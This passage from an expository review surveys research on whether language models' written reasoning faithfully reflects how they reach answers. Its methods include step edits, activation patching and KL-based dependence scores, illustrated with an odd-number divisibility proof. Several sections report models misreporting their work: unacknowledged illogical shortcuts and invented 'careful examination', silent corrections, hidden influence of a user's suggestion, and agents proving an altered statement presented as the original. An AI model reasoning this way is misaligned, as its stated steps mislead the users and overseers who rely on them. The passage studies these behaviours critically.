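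Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, gave the predicted answer after 88.2% of 873 such edits. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane then repeated the test with activation patching, which leaves the visible text unchanged. They ran the model on a version of the prompt that leads it to write "Mesk", recorded its internal activations at that word, and copied them into the original run at the word "Toval". This produced the predicted answer in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when they copied the activations to a random position outside the step.

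They conclude that editing the text overstates how far the model's answers depend on its stated steps. On matched cases, the difference was 11.4 percentage points. This may be because the model can reread an edited transcript and react to the inconsistency. But patching may understate the effect. When they patched the underlying fact in the prompt, which should set an upper limit, the model gave the predicted answer in only 83% of cases.

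The smaller model Qwen3-1.7B relied less on its stated steps as the chains grew longer. Patching produced the predicted answer in 68.4% of cases with two facts but in 29.7% with six. Text edits gave rates 9 to 19 points higher, so they would have understated this weakness.

These puzzles are unusually favourable to step interventions. The names are invented, so the model can't remember the answer from training, and it must use every fact in the chain. A model proving the odd-number theorem has the conclusion in its prompt and has probably seen the standard proof many times. It can therefore return to the right argument much more easily after an edit, so it would probably follow altered steps less often.

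### Decorative and consequential steps

Other studies estimate how many steps in a trace have any effect on the answer. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, call a step decorative if it appears useful but has minimal influence on the model's answer. They alter a step by making small random changes to its numbers. They then stop the reasoning immediately after it, add the words "The final result is", and record the probability of the answer that the model gave after its full reasoning. They do this twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered as well. The score is the average of the two effects:

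score = ½ (|p₁ − p₂| + |q₁ − q₂|)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the answer with the original and the altered step when the earlier steps are intact, and q₁ and q₂ are the corresponding probabilities when the earlier steps are altered. Suppose p₁ = 0.96, p₂ = 0.95, q₁ = 0.40 and q₂ = 0.10. Altering this step lowers the probability of the answer by only 0.01 when the earlier steps are intact, but by 0.30 when they are altered too. The score is ½ (0.01 + 0.30) = 0.155, so the step has a clear effect that comparing only p₁ and p₂ would have missed.

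Zhao and colleagues treat a step as decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. In a revised version of their paper that includes newer models, about 35% of the steps by Kimi-K2.6, which has around a trillion parameters, scored this low on MATH, a set of competition problems. The share was nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B and nearly 60% for Qwen3.6-35B. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations, and some were checks of earlier work.

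Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps and asking for the answer again largely preserved accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. Training a smaller Nemotron model on reasoning without the low-scoring steps cut its average output length on MATH from 732 tokens to 488 with no loss of accuracy. This is a one-third reduction, although the paper describes it as 66%.

Stopping the reasoning right after a step can understate the step's importance. For example, writing n as 2k + 1 may not help a model guess the answer immediately, but the next three lines of the proof depend on it. Changing numbers is also a poor way to alter a step such as "k(k + 1) is even". A proof may also need a step that the answer doesn't, because half of an argument can be enough to guess a number but not to prove a theorem.

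In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) had a model continue its reasoning to the end 50 times from just before a step and 50 times from just after it, then compared how often it reached its original answer. The difference is the step's advantage, a term from reinforcement learning. For example, a model working on a geometry problem wrote two similar remarks about a possible mistake. One did not change its chance of reaching its original answer, but the other, which identified a sign error in the position of a point, raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%.

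Du and colleagues call a step consequential if they are at least 95% confident that it shifts the probability by more than 0.1. On their main set of mathematical problems, only 1.8% of Qwen3-1.7B's steps met this standard with the model's thinking mode off, and fewer did with it on. This is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' result for Kimi-K2.6, which counts steps with almost no effect, because most steps probably fall between almost no effect and a large one.

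Difficulty also affects whether a response contains a consequential step. Nearly every response to problems from AIME, a hard American competition, had at least one, while responses to easier problems often had none. On an easy problem, the model is likely to reach the right answer whatever it writes next, so no single step can raise the probability of a correct answer by much. Any strong model would find the odd-number theorem this easy. To measure large effects, a tester should choose theorems that the model can prove only some of the time.

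Du and colleagues found that language models are poor at picking out the important steps by reading the reasoning, though this would take much less computation than controlled tests. They scored these model judges by average precision, which is high when a ranking places the truly consequential steps near the top. The best judge without special training scored about one ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allows. Judges trained for the task did better on responses with wrong answers, scoring 0.28 to 0.30 when about 0.6 was possible. On correct responses they reached only 0.065 to 0.10, with a ceiling between 0.51 and 0.64. Influential steps are therefore likely to be hardest to identify by reading when the proof is correct.

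### Why a step without an effect may still matter

When intervening on a step has no effect, the model may have ignored the step or recovered the same information elsewhere. Du and colleagues give the example of a long logical expression that a strong model can evaluate correctly from any point in its reasoning. Evaluating one part of the expression is logically necessary, but the step has zero advantage because the model would almost certainly have done the same work anyway.

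The same applies to step 3 of the odd-number proof. If the model restarts just before that step, it will probably state again that k(k + 1) is even, and the proof will succeed just as often. If the tester deletes the step and has the model continue from there, the model may still use the fact without stating it. Neither result would show that the fact played no part in the original proof.

The text itself can also be redundant. Suppose the model had already tried k = 1, 2 and 3 in its reasoning trace and written that the products 2, 6 and 12 are all even. Altering only step 3 or only these examples leaves the other in place, so either edit alone might have no effect, while making both might change the proof.

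Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) note in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* that changing a single step often has no measurable effect, so they removed whole sets of steps. They took correct solutions to mathematical problems that the models usually failed without reasoning, and cut each solution off once it contained enough to reach the answer. They then tried removing steps one at a time, keeping a removal only if the model still gave the right answer in at least four out of five attempts and might plausibly have written the remaining text.

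Removing steps in an order based on the model's internal signals left a core of 18% to 31% of the steps, depending on the model and the dataset. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the order by reading the text, the cores were larger, at 31% to 43%. A random order left 22% to 33%, though the random procedure could try to remove every step, while Gemini had first made its own selection of steps. A classifier trained on the model's activations distinguished important steps from removable ones with an accuracy of about 80% or more, without any rerunning, while Gemini reached at most 60%.

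The model may still have used a step that is outside the core. If two steps contain the same information, the procedure can remove either one but not both, and the order in which it tries them determines which one stays. In the example above, one order would keep the general claim that k(k + 1) is even and another would keep the three products, even if the model had used both.

A small experiment by Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, is consistent with this kind of redundancy. For ten questions, they replaced steps with incompatible alternatives and regenerated everything that followed. A step scored highly if the model consistently failed to reach its original correct result after that step was replaced. When the researchers removed steps that appeared unnecessary, the average score rose from 0.41 to 0.88 and the lowest from 0.21 to 0.67.

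Chen and colleagues interpret the low initial scores as a sign that much of the reasoning was dispensable. Removing dispensable steps would raise the average score, but the highest score also rose, from 0.60 to 1.00. If these are scores for individual steps, removing the low-scoring ones could not in itself have raised the maximum, so some of the remaining steps must have become harder to replace because pruning also removed their substitutes. With only ten questions, this is at most suggestive.

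### A step intervention for proofs

All these studies depend on a final answer. von Recum and colleagues compare numbers, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane compare names, and Zhao and colleagues measure the probability of one particular answer. Han and colleagues also examine the reasoning, but only to determine which answer it supports. None of these scores would work for a proof. The prompt already states the conclusion and a model will usually try to end there, so a test for proofs has to score the steps leading to it.

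The dependency graph makes this possible, because a tester can use it to work out which later steps should change. The procedure could be as follows:

1. Have the model prove the theorem, and draw the dependency graph of its proof.
2. Choose a step and write a replacement in the model's own style.
3. Before rerunning anything, write down how each later step should read if the model follows the replacement.
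4. Make the same change wherever the step's content appears, including in the reasoning trace, and remove the text that came after it.
5. Have the model continue, say, 20 times from the altered text, 20 times from the original text and 20 times from a version with the step paraphrased.
6. Match the steps in each continuation to the original ones by their content, and score the steps that should change separately from those that should not.

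The fourth instruction guards against the model copying the original step from its reasoning trace, which it could do if a tester altered only the written proof.

The longer theorem from the previous section, that 24 divides n² − 1 when n shares no factor with 6, is a better example than the original because part of its proof does not depend on k. The table shows what should happen after two edits.

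| Original step | Rests on | If step 1 becomes "n = 2k − 1" | If step 2 becomes "n² − 1 = 2k(k + 1)" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. n = 2k + 1 | n is odd | (altered) | (comes earlier) |
| 2. n² − 1 = 4k(k + 1) | step 1 | n² − 1 = 4k(k − 1) | (altered) |
| 3. k(k + 1) is even | step 1, which introduces k | k(k − 1) is even | no change |
| 4. 8 divides n² − 1 | steps 2 and 3 | no change | 4 divides n² − 1 |
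| 5. 3 divides n² − 1 | n is not a multiple of 3 | no change | no change |
| 6. 24 divides n² − 1 | steps 4 and 5 | no change | 12 divides n² − 1 |

The false version of step 2 should lead the model to conclude only that 12 divides n² − 1, which falls short of the theorem. This edit is more revealing than "k(k + 1) is divisible by 4", which would give 48 as a divisor and still allow the model to conclude that 24 divides n² − 1. A model that gets from 2k(k + 1) to 24 without comment has either corrected the step or made a new mistake.

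Two separate scores are more informative than one. After the edit to step 2, steps 4 and 6 should change and steps 3 and 5 should not. A model that ignores the edit scores 0% on the first pair and 100% on the second. A model that follows the edit but drops its argument about 3 scores 100% on the first pair and 50% on the second. The averages, 50% and 75%, would not show what went wrong in either case.

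As with theorem alterations, the unedited and paraphrased versions show how much the proof changes from random sampling and wording alone. If step 5 disappears clearly more often after the edit than in either of these versions, the edit has probably disturbed a part of the proof that doesn't depend on the edited step.

Open corrections should be counted separately because they show that the model took the altered line into account, but not that the original line had led it to the conclusion. The results of von Recum and colleagues suggest that strong models may openly correct nearly every false step, in which case the test would provide little evidence of whether the original steps led to the conclusion.

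The edit to step 1 avoids this problem because it is true. Every odd number can be written as 2k − 1 as well as 2k + 1, so the model has nothing to correct, but the edit should change the next two lines. A model that reads "n = 2k − 1" and then writes "n² − 1 = 4k(k + 1)" is probably reciting the usual proof. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's puzzles have a similar advantage, since the altered step leads to a definite new answer. Some steps won't have a true edit, and true edits test only whether the model uses the particular form of a step.

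A dependency graph also leaves out some of the reasons for writing a step. Step 3, that k(k + 1) is even, doesn't logically depend on step 2, but a model has little reason to mention it unless k(k + 1) has already appeared in the factorisation. If the tester changes step 2 to n² − 1 = 4k(k + 2), a model that follows the edit may sensibly drop step 3 and look at k(k + 2) instead. A tester relying on the graph would expect no change in step 3 and count this against the model. Edits should therefore preserve the expressions that later steps discuss, as changing step 2 to n² − 1 = 2k(k + 1) does, or the tester's predictions should allow for steps that change because the model no longer has a reason to write them.

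The method also requires editing the model's reasoning trace, and Han and colleagues found that providers of closed models often block direct edits. When the researchers supplied the altered reasoning in a conversation instead, the models frequently treated it as the user's input and not as their own reasoning. A tester can still edit a written proof and ask a closed model to continue it, but this would test how the model handles someone else's proof. Even with an open model, each altered step requires dozens of new proofs, which is practical for an audit but much less so for a program that has to choose each step while the model is writing.

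## Measurements of what each step of a fixed text depends on

A tester can reuse the text the model has already written, instead of generating new proofs, and change only the context in which the model processes each line. The tester removes an earlier step or a phrase from the prompt and records how the model's next-token probabilities change at every position in the text.

### Scoring one text in two contexts

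A common measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P and Q are the model's next-token probabilities with and without the removed text, then

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(token) · log(P(token) / Q(token)).

The divergence is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose a model has written "n² − 1 = 4k(k" in the odd-number proof. With step 1 (n = 2k + 1) in the context, it gives "+" a probability of 0.98 and "−" a probability of 0.02. Without step 1, it gives them 0.70 and 0.30, since n might have been 2k − 1. These invented numbers give a divergence of about 0.28. The sum of the divergences for all the tokens in a line measures how much the line depends on step 1.

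Measuring a fixed text avoids several difficulties that proofs create for tests built on labels. There is only one proof, so the tester has no methods to compare, and each sum runs over the vocabulary rather than all possible proofs. The measurement also involves no sampling, so it doesn't need repeated runs.

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, also avoid rerunning the model, since it can compensate for an altered step as it continues, but they alter the model instead of the text. They train a copy of the model to be less likely to write a particular step, then measure how much this changes the copy's confidence in the answer that the original model gives from the preceding text. Removing low-scoring steps from 50 correct solutions generally preserved accuracy better than removing steps chosen by attention or entropy. The method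 is hard to apply to a proof, which has no short answer on which to measure confidence, and it requires a separate altered copy of the model for every step.

### Reusing the random draws

Another remedy for sampling noise is to generate new text with the same random draws as the original. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, treat token selection as a fixed rule applied to random numbers. At each position, the program draws a number from a Gumbel distribution for every token in the vocabulary, adds it to the logarithm of that token's probability, and picks the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it. After an edit, the program can reuse the original draws at each position. Setting the same random seed isn't enough, because the new run starts partway through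 the text and would apply the first draws to the wrong position.

In the researchers' example, Llama 3 8B-Instruct had written a story about a Captain Lyra, and they changed her name to Maeve in the opening sentence. The new story diverged after a few tokens with fresh random draws, but reusing the original draws kept the whole next sentence the same. The plot still changed later, with Maeve wishing for her lost love to return, whereas Lyra had lost her treasure. In a larger test on two models, reusing the draws kept the new text closer to the original than fresh sampling did.

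For a proof, this means any difference between the two versions must come from the edit, since an unedited rerun would reproduce the proof exactly. The difference may still be trivial, because even a character's name can change a plot. A lack of difference is harder to interpret. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) shows how to infer the random draws from a finished text when nobody has stored them, but *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that inferred draws always make the original token more probable. If a model returns to its original step 4 after an edit to step 3, the draws may be part of the reason, so a tester would still need fresh runs to conclude that the model had ignored the edit.

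### Splitting a step's dependence in two

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, build a faithfulness score from comparisons on a fixed text. Their idea is that a step should depend mainly on the earlier steps that justify it. The procedure is:

1. The model writes a solution in numbered steps, followed by a final answer.
2. Another language model, the extractor, reads the solution and lists the supports of each step. These are a minimal set of earlier steps from which the step follows, given the problem.
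3. A program computes the original model's next-token probabilities throughout each step in three contexts: the problem with all the earlier steps, the problem with the supports only, and the problem alone. The part of the step already written stays in the context each time.
4. For each step, D1 is the total KL divergence between the context with all earlier steps and the one with only the supports. D2 is the total divergence between the context with only the supports and the one with the problem alone.

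D2 measures the dependence that the supports explain, and D1 measures the dependence on other earlier text. Unfaithfulness is the share that the supports do not explain:

unfaithfulness = D1 / (D1 + D2)

For a whole solution, the program first sums D1 and D2 over all the steps and the answer. The answer-level score uses only the final answer's tokens. The table applies the definitions to the odd-number proof, with invented values for D1 and D2.

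| Step | Supports | D1 | D2 | Unfaithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. n = 2k + 1 | none | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| 2. n² − 1 = 4k(k + 1) | step 1 | 0 | 9.0 | 0 |
| 3. k(k + 1) is even | step 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.60 |
| 4. 8 divides n² − 1 | steps 2 and 3 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.08 |
| Whole proof | | 3.5 | 16.5 | 0.175 |

Some of the zeros would appear regardless of what the model did. Step 1 has no earlier steps to depend on. Step 2's only earlier step is also its support, so two of the three contexts are identical and D1 must be 0. In a real example from Liu and colleagues, a model finds the area of a circle in four steps, each supported by the one before. The second step scores 0 for the same reason, and the whole solution scores 0.047.

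### Testing the score with hidden hints

To validate the score, Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, help that it was not allowed to mention. One prompt contained the model's own earlier answer, attributed to a highly qualified expert. Another contained an outline of its earlier solution. They expected the endorsed answer to affect the answer-level score and the outline to affect the score for the whole solution. Two of the datasets contain mathematical problems, and 2WikiMultiHopQA has questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages.

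| Dataset | Part scored | No hint | Endorsed answer | Outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | answer | 0.031 | 0.050 | 0.034 |
| MATH | whole solution | 0.177 | 0.172 | 0.189 |
| Omni-MATH-2 | answer | 0.029 | 0.062 | 0.040 |
| Omni-MATH-2 | whole solution | 0.197 | 0.196 | 0.205 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | answer | 0.055 | 0.077 | 0.061 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | whole solution | 0.260 | 0.242 | 0.328 |

The scores moved as expected, though the outline had only a small effect on the mathematical problems. But the result for the endorsed answer has another possible explanation. The hint is in the prompt, and if the program also includes it when computing the scores, the model can predict the answer without any of the steps. D2 would then shrink, and the ratio would rise even if D1 stayed the same. For example, a D1 of 0.3 gives a ratio of 0.031 when D2 is 9.3 and 0.050 when D2 is 5.7. Liu and colleagues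 report only the ratios for this test, so the answer may have come to depend more on earlier text outside its supports, or just less on the supports.

The scores were not consistently linked to correctness. Liu and colleagues measured the link with Cliff's delta, the chance that a random wrong answer scores higher than a random right one, minus the chance of the reverse. For the answer-level score of Qwen3-30B-A3B, delta was −0.12 on both mathematical datasets and 0.25 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. A faithful account can lead to a wrong answer, so this inconsistency doesn't count against the score.

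Answer-level unfaithfulness rose consistently with the model's uncertainty about the answer, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.80 across models and datasets. Part of this correlation may come from the measure itself, because D1 is close to 0 when a model is nearly certain of the same answer with and without the extra text.

### Training on the decomposition

Liu and colleagues also tried to lower unfaithfulness by training. In their standard fine-tuning, the model attempts each problem once and then trains on its own correct solutions. The faithfulness-aware version adds a small reward for assigning a high probability to each step when only its supports are in the context. A joint version also deletes steps that don't lead to the answer before training. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

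| Training | Unfaithfulness, MATH | Accuracy, MATH | Unfaithfulness, Omni-MATH-2 | Accuracy, Omni-MATH-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1726 | 75.7% | 0.2205 | 34.3% |
| Standard | 0.1977 | 78.2% | 0.2210 | 35.9% |
| Faithfulness-aware | 0.1966 | 78.5% | 0.2183 | 35.9% |
| Joint | 0.1825 | 78.8% | 0.2085 | 35.9% |

On MATH, standard fine-tuning raised unfaithfulness by 0.025, and the faithfulness-aware version reversed only 0.001 of that, less than the standard error of about 0.006. Increasing the weight on the reward didn't reliably help, and at the highest learning rate, unfaithfulness rose with the weight. The joint version worked better, and at the lowest learning rate it brought unfaithfulness back to about its level before training.

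Standard fine-tuning does not always have this effect. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it lowered unfaithfulness from 0.274 to 0.220 for Ministral-3-3B, a smaller model. Liu and colleagues call the gains from faithfulness-aware training relatively modest. Their method needs no altered questions, unlike the counterfactual training of Hase and Potts, but it uses final answers to decide which solutions to keep.

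### Where an unmentioned suggestion acts

Holding the text fixed can also show how a phrase in the prompt affects a response that never mentions it. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, computed the next-token probabilities for one fixed response under two prompts. Both prompts gave an account of a real-life dispute and asked whether the account's author was in the wrong. One added that the user thought the author was in the wrong but was curious what the model thought.

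The suggestion lowered accuracy, measured against an online community's judgements, from 76.2% to 72.6% for Gemma-4-E4B-it and from 72.3% to 62.5% for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. A search of 500 responses from each model found explicit acknowledgements of the suggestion in at least 4 of Gemma's and 113 of DeepSeek's.

To find where the suggestion acted, Im and colleagues trained a small network to adjust the model's activations so that its next-token probabilities under one prompt would match those under the other. They then estimated which adjustments contributed most. Many of these were at the words of the question or at spaces, line breaks and punctuation, rather than at the words that expressed the argument.

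Activation patching in the original models supported this. Copying the activations at these positions from one prompt's run to the other closed 16.2% of the gap between the two sets of probabilities for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek, several times as much as copying them at random positions. Most of the suggestion's effect has therefore not been located. In one example, copying activations from the run without the suggestion into the run with it made Gemma more likely to write that it would "determine", rather than "choose", whether the author was in the wrong.

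The study covers one suggestion and one kind of ethical judgement, but the comparison would also work for a proof. A tester could prompt a model to prove the odd-number theorem with a hint to use remainders, then score the resulting proof with and without the hint. The largest change would probably come at the opening line, which introduces remainders. After that line, the model is likely to continue with remainders even without the hint. An average over the whole proof could therefore make the hint look unimportant even if it had determined the method, so the tester should examine the changes line by line.

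### Errors in the dependency graph

The decomposition's scores also depend on the extractor's list of supports, which is a further source of error. For step 3 of the odd-number proof, that k(k + 1) is even, an extractor could reasonably list no supports, step 1 alone, or both step 1 and step 2, where the product first appears. The next table continues the invented example to show how much one entry can change the scores. For simplicity, it keeps the sum of D1 and D2 for step 3 at 5.0.

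| Supports listed for step 3 | D1 for step 3 | D2 for step 3 | Unfaithfulness of the whole proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5.0 | 0 | 0.275 |
| step 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.175 |
| steps 1 and 2 | 0 | 5.0 | 0.025 |

The model and its text are the same in all three rows. Liu and colleagues instructed the extractor to include an earlier step if the new one reuses its result, but not to connect steps merely because they discuss the same object. These instructions don't settle which row is right.

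Different extractors mostly agreed. Liu and colleagues had DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.8 Flash draw graphs for the same MATH solutions. They compared the arrows using the F1 score, which is 1 when two graphs have the same arrows and 0 when they share none. Each pair of extractors scored between 0.92 and 0.95.

Unfaithfulness for whole solutions was 0.192, 0.198 or 0.209, depending on the extractor. That range of 0.017 is wider than the 0.013 increase that the hidden outline produced on MATH, so researchers should not compare scores based on different extractors. Answer-level scores varied less, from 0.027 to 0.028. Liu and colleagues compared the extractors with one another but not with graphs drawn by people, so this test would not reveal errors that all three share.

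The layout of the text also affects the scores. When Qwen3-30B-A3B could choose its own format, another language model had to divide the solution into steps, and the answer-level score without a hint was 0.092 instead of 0.031. The endorsed answer still roughly doubled the score, to 0.185.

### Applying the measure to proofs

In principle, the decomposition works for any text with steps, including a proof. But the published tests all use problems with a final answer, and proofs differ from solutions to such problems in several ways.

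In a proof, however, the model can predict "8 divides n² − 1" from the theorem alone, so D1 and D2 may both be tiny for those words, and a ratio of two tiny numbers is unreliable. The answer-level score, which responded most clearly to the endorsed answer, therefore has no good equivalent for proofs. A tester would have to use the scores for intermediate steps and report the sum of D1 and D2 alongside each ratio.

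A step may also have more than one sufficient set of supports. Suppose a reasoning trace proves the odd-number theorem by writing n as 2k + 1, proves it again by checking the remainders 1, 3, 5 and 7, and then concludes that 8 divides n² − 1. Either argument is enough, but the definition requires the extractor to pick one minimal set. If it picks the argument about k and the model's conclusion depended on the remainders, that dependence counts as unfaithful even though the text includes the remainders. A possible remedy is to compute the score for each sufficient set and report the range.

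An invalid step has the opposite problem, because no set of supports is sufficient. If the proof claims that k(k + 1) is divisible by 4, the extractor can list the steps that the claim appears to use, but they do not satisfy the definition. The method is therefore less useful for unchecked proofs, where readers most need help.

The most serious difficulty is that text depends on earlier text for many reasons that don't make it unfaithful. In one problem from Liu and colleagues, the task is to find f(0), given an equation that a function f satisfies for every x. The model substitutes x = 0, 1, 2 and −1 in four consecutive steps with nearly identical wording. The last two substitutions don't contribute to the answer, yet they account for 32% of the solution's total dependence on earlier steps. Because they have no supports, all of that dependence is D1, so the solution's unfaithfulness is at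 least 0.32. The model is probably just continuing a pattern that any reader can see.

Proofs are full of such patterns. They reuse notation, treat similar cases in similar words, and introduce facts, such as that k(k + 1) is even, only when they become useful. Deleting earlier steps also produces unusual contexts in which k may appear without a definition, and part of D1 may be the model's response to the missing definition. The theory requires averaging over everything the missing steps might have contained, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that deletion only approximates this.

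A control could separate some of these effects. When scoring step 3, a tester could replace step 2 with a line in the same style about a different product, such as n² − 1 = 4k(k + 2), instead of deleting it. If step 3 becomes much harder to predict, it depends on the content of step 2. If its probabilities hardly change, the dependence D1 recorded was mostly on style and layout.

A low score is also ambiguous. A model reciting a memorised proof may find step 4 easy to predict from steps 2 and 3 because those lines come before it in the textbook. D2 would be large and the proof would look faithful, although the model had only recalled the next line. Changing step 1 to n = 2k − 1 and rerunning the proof can expose recitation, but scoring the original text cannot. The fixed-text scores are better suited to choosing where to intervene, because each step needs scoring in only three contexts, compared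 with the sixty continuations in the procedure for step interventions. In the invented example, a tester would see the high D1 for step 3, edit step 2 and check whether the next line changes with it.

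## Observation of unaltered mathematical reasoning

Step interventions and theorem alterations show how a model responds to a tester's changes, but not what its mathematics looks like without them. Some researchers have therefore read models' solutions to ordinary problems and looked for steps that could not have justified what came next.

### Shortcuts in competition problems

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, studied solutions to problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for undergraduates. They searched for what they call unfaithful illogical shortcuts, which are clearly invalid steps that a solution relies on and never acknowledges. The procedure was:

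1. Keep the 215 problems, out of 326, whose answers are hard to guess.
2. Have a model solve them, and discard every solution with a wrong answer, since it is more likely to contain an ordinary mistake.
3. Use a language model to split each remaining solution into steps and mark those that lead to the answer.
4. Have Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, answer eight yes-or-no questions about each step.
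5. Read every solution in which all eight answers fit the pattern of a shortcut.

Four of the questions establish whether the solution depends on the step. It does if the argument uses the step, no other approach replaces it, no later line retracts it, and the other steps don't form a valid solution without it. Two more questions concern whether the deduction is obviously invalid and whether it might be a reasonable simplification. The last two concern whether the step made the answer easier to reach and whether the model acknowledged the flaw.

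The study's choice of problems limits what it can show about proofs. Its filter is meant to remove problems that ask the solver to prove a given statement, because reaching a conclusion already stated in the problem is poor evidence of having solved it. The study therefore relies on final answers, as most of the controlled tests do.

| Model | Correct solutions | Solutions with a confirmed shortcut | Rate |
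|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69 | 13 | 18.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking mode | 114 | 5 | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 81 | 3 | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 (thinking model) | 172 | 2 | 1.2% |
| Qwen 72B | 41 | 10 | 24.4% |
| QwQ 32B Preview (thinking model) | 115 | 1 | 0.9% |

The last two rates differ from the published ones. The paper gives 8.70% for Qwen and 2.44% for QwQ, which equal 10/115 and 1/41, so the two totals appear to be swapped. Elsewhere it gives Qwen 51 correct solutions, which would make the rate 19.6%. With any of these figures, each developer's thinking model had a lower rate than its ordinary model. The counts are small, and Arcuschin and colleagues treat the rates as lower bounds.

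These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones. For the 2026 version of the paper, the researchers repeated the judging with a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but kept the old solutions. The new judge flagged 9.9% to 43.1% of solutions, depending on the model that wrote them. Nobody appears to have checked these flags by hand, so the figures are not comparable with those in the table.

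### One solution, line by line

Problem A1 of the 2024 competition asks for which positive integers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers a, b and c. The answer is n = 1 only. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its thinking mode, reached that answer in ten steps, of which these lines matter most:

- **Step 4** shows that n = 1 works, using a = 3 and b = 2. The left side is 6 + 6 = 12, which is 4 × 3, so c must be 3. The solution as printed gives c = 2, though this may be a copying error, since the paper prints the values differently in two places.
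- **Step 9** turns to n = 2 and tries a = 1 and b = 2. The left side is 2 + 12 = 14, which is 4 × 3.5, and 3.5 is not the square of an integer. So this choice of a and b fails, as the model states.
- **The end of step 9** reads "After careful examination of the constraints, I find that for n ≥ 2" there are no solutions. One failed trial has become a claim about every exponent from 2 upwards and every choice of a, b and c.
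- **Step 10** concludes that n = 1 is the only answer.

The missing argument takes only a few lines. If n is 3 or more, the equation forces b to be even, then a, then c. Halving all three gives a smaller solution, and since positive integers can't keep shrinking forever, no solution exists. For n = 2, the same argument works with multiples of 3 in place of even numbers.

The model gives no support for its claim that no solutions exist. The words "after careful examination" make this more than an ordinary gap, because they refer to an examination that does not appear in the solution.

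### Rival explanations for the shortcuts

To test whether the models had memorised the answers, Arcuschin and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on ten problems from the 2024 competition, which took place after the models' stated training cutoffs. The model flagged shortcuts in 17 of its own solutions, and a manual review confirmed 14. Memorised answers are therefore unlikely to explain every shortcut. The test doesn't give a usable rate, because the paper reports 91 correct solutions but only 50 attempts (five on each problem).

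Claude 3.7 Sonnet could usually tell that a shortcut was illogical when asked about it in a separate conversation, though it may not have noticed the problem while writing. It rejected 17 of the 21 shortcut steps and only about 7% of the others. Its judgements of whole solutions are weaker evidence, because it found at least one clearly illogical step in all 13 solutions with confirmed shortcuts but also in 40 of the 56 without one.

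The researchers also had the model solve those 13 problems twice more, and 17 of the 26 new solutions (65%) contained shortcuts. They compare this rate with the original 18.8%, but the original rate covers only correct solutions. Among the 13 new solutions with correct answers, 5 had shortcuts, or 38%. Shortcuts seem to recur on particular problems, though less strongly than the researchers suggest. The other 12 solutions with shortcuts had wrong answers, so a study restricted to correct solutions misses many shortcuts.

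In a related study, researchers looked for silent corrections on easier problems. In one problem, Raj has eaten 70 bananas and has twice as many left in his basket. GPT-4o called the number in the basket y and wrote y = 2 × y, then two steps later wrote y = 2 × 70 = 140 without mentioning the change. Across five models from 2024, the judge flagged at most 2.1% of correct solutions on any dataset, and the researchers suspected that the models had memorised the answers in those cases. Silent corrections were much more common when Han and colleagues inserted flawed reasoning, but the rate without inserted errors may be low because the models made few mistakes to correct.

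### Unsupported premises in research-level proofs

First Proof is a set of ten questions that arose in mathematicians' own unpublished research. In *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-tier Google model, generate eight proofs for three of these questions. None reached a correct result, and a manual reading showed that each relied on at least one unsupported claim.

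One question is whether shifting a probability measure from quantum field theory produces an equivalent measure, meaning one that gives probability zero to exactly the same events. The answer is no. One proof started from the claim, presented as "a fundamental result in constructive field theory", that the measure is equivalent to a simpler one. This claim is false, but the rest of the proof follows correctly from it.

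An automated check caught only four of the eight proofs with unsupported steps. It searched for phrases such as "well-known", "clearly" and "standard argument", and a smaller model then judged whether each matching sentence made an important claim without support. The model flagged five sentences, and the manual reading confirmed all five. The other four proofs used none of these phrases in their unsupported steps. One applied a real theorem about integrals to an integral with an extra factor that the theorem doesn't cover. Catching this error requires comparing the theorem's conditions with the situation in the proof, the skill that Xu and colleagues tested with altered lemmas.

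The eight-out-of-eight result isn't an estimate of how often models do this, because Banerjee and Bhattacharjee chose questions on which stronger models had already failed in similar ways, and the judgments rest on a single manual reading. The sample also has no correct proofs for comparison. Such a comparison matters because mathematicians also appeal to standard results without proving them, so an unsupported premise doesn't by itself distinguish a bad proof from a good one.

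### Proving a different statement

A proof can also be sound in every line but prove a different statement from the one the user gave. *QED* (2026) describes a system in which several AI agents plan, write and check proofs for open research problems. While building it with coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, An, Ye and colleagues observed that models sometimes changed the problem slightly and presented the result as a proof of the original. A model might strengthen an assumption, weaken the conclusion or prove only a special case. For the theorem that 8 divides n² − 1 for every odd n, a proof that begins "let n = 4m + 1" would be valid but leave out half the odd numbers.

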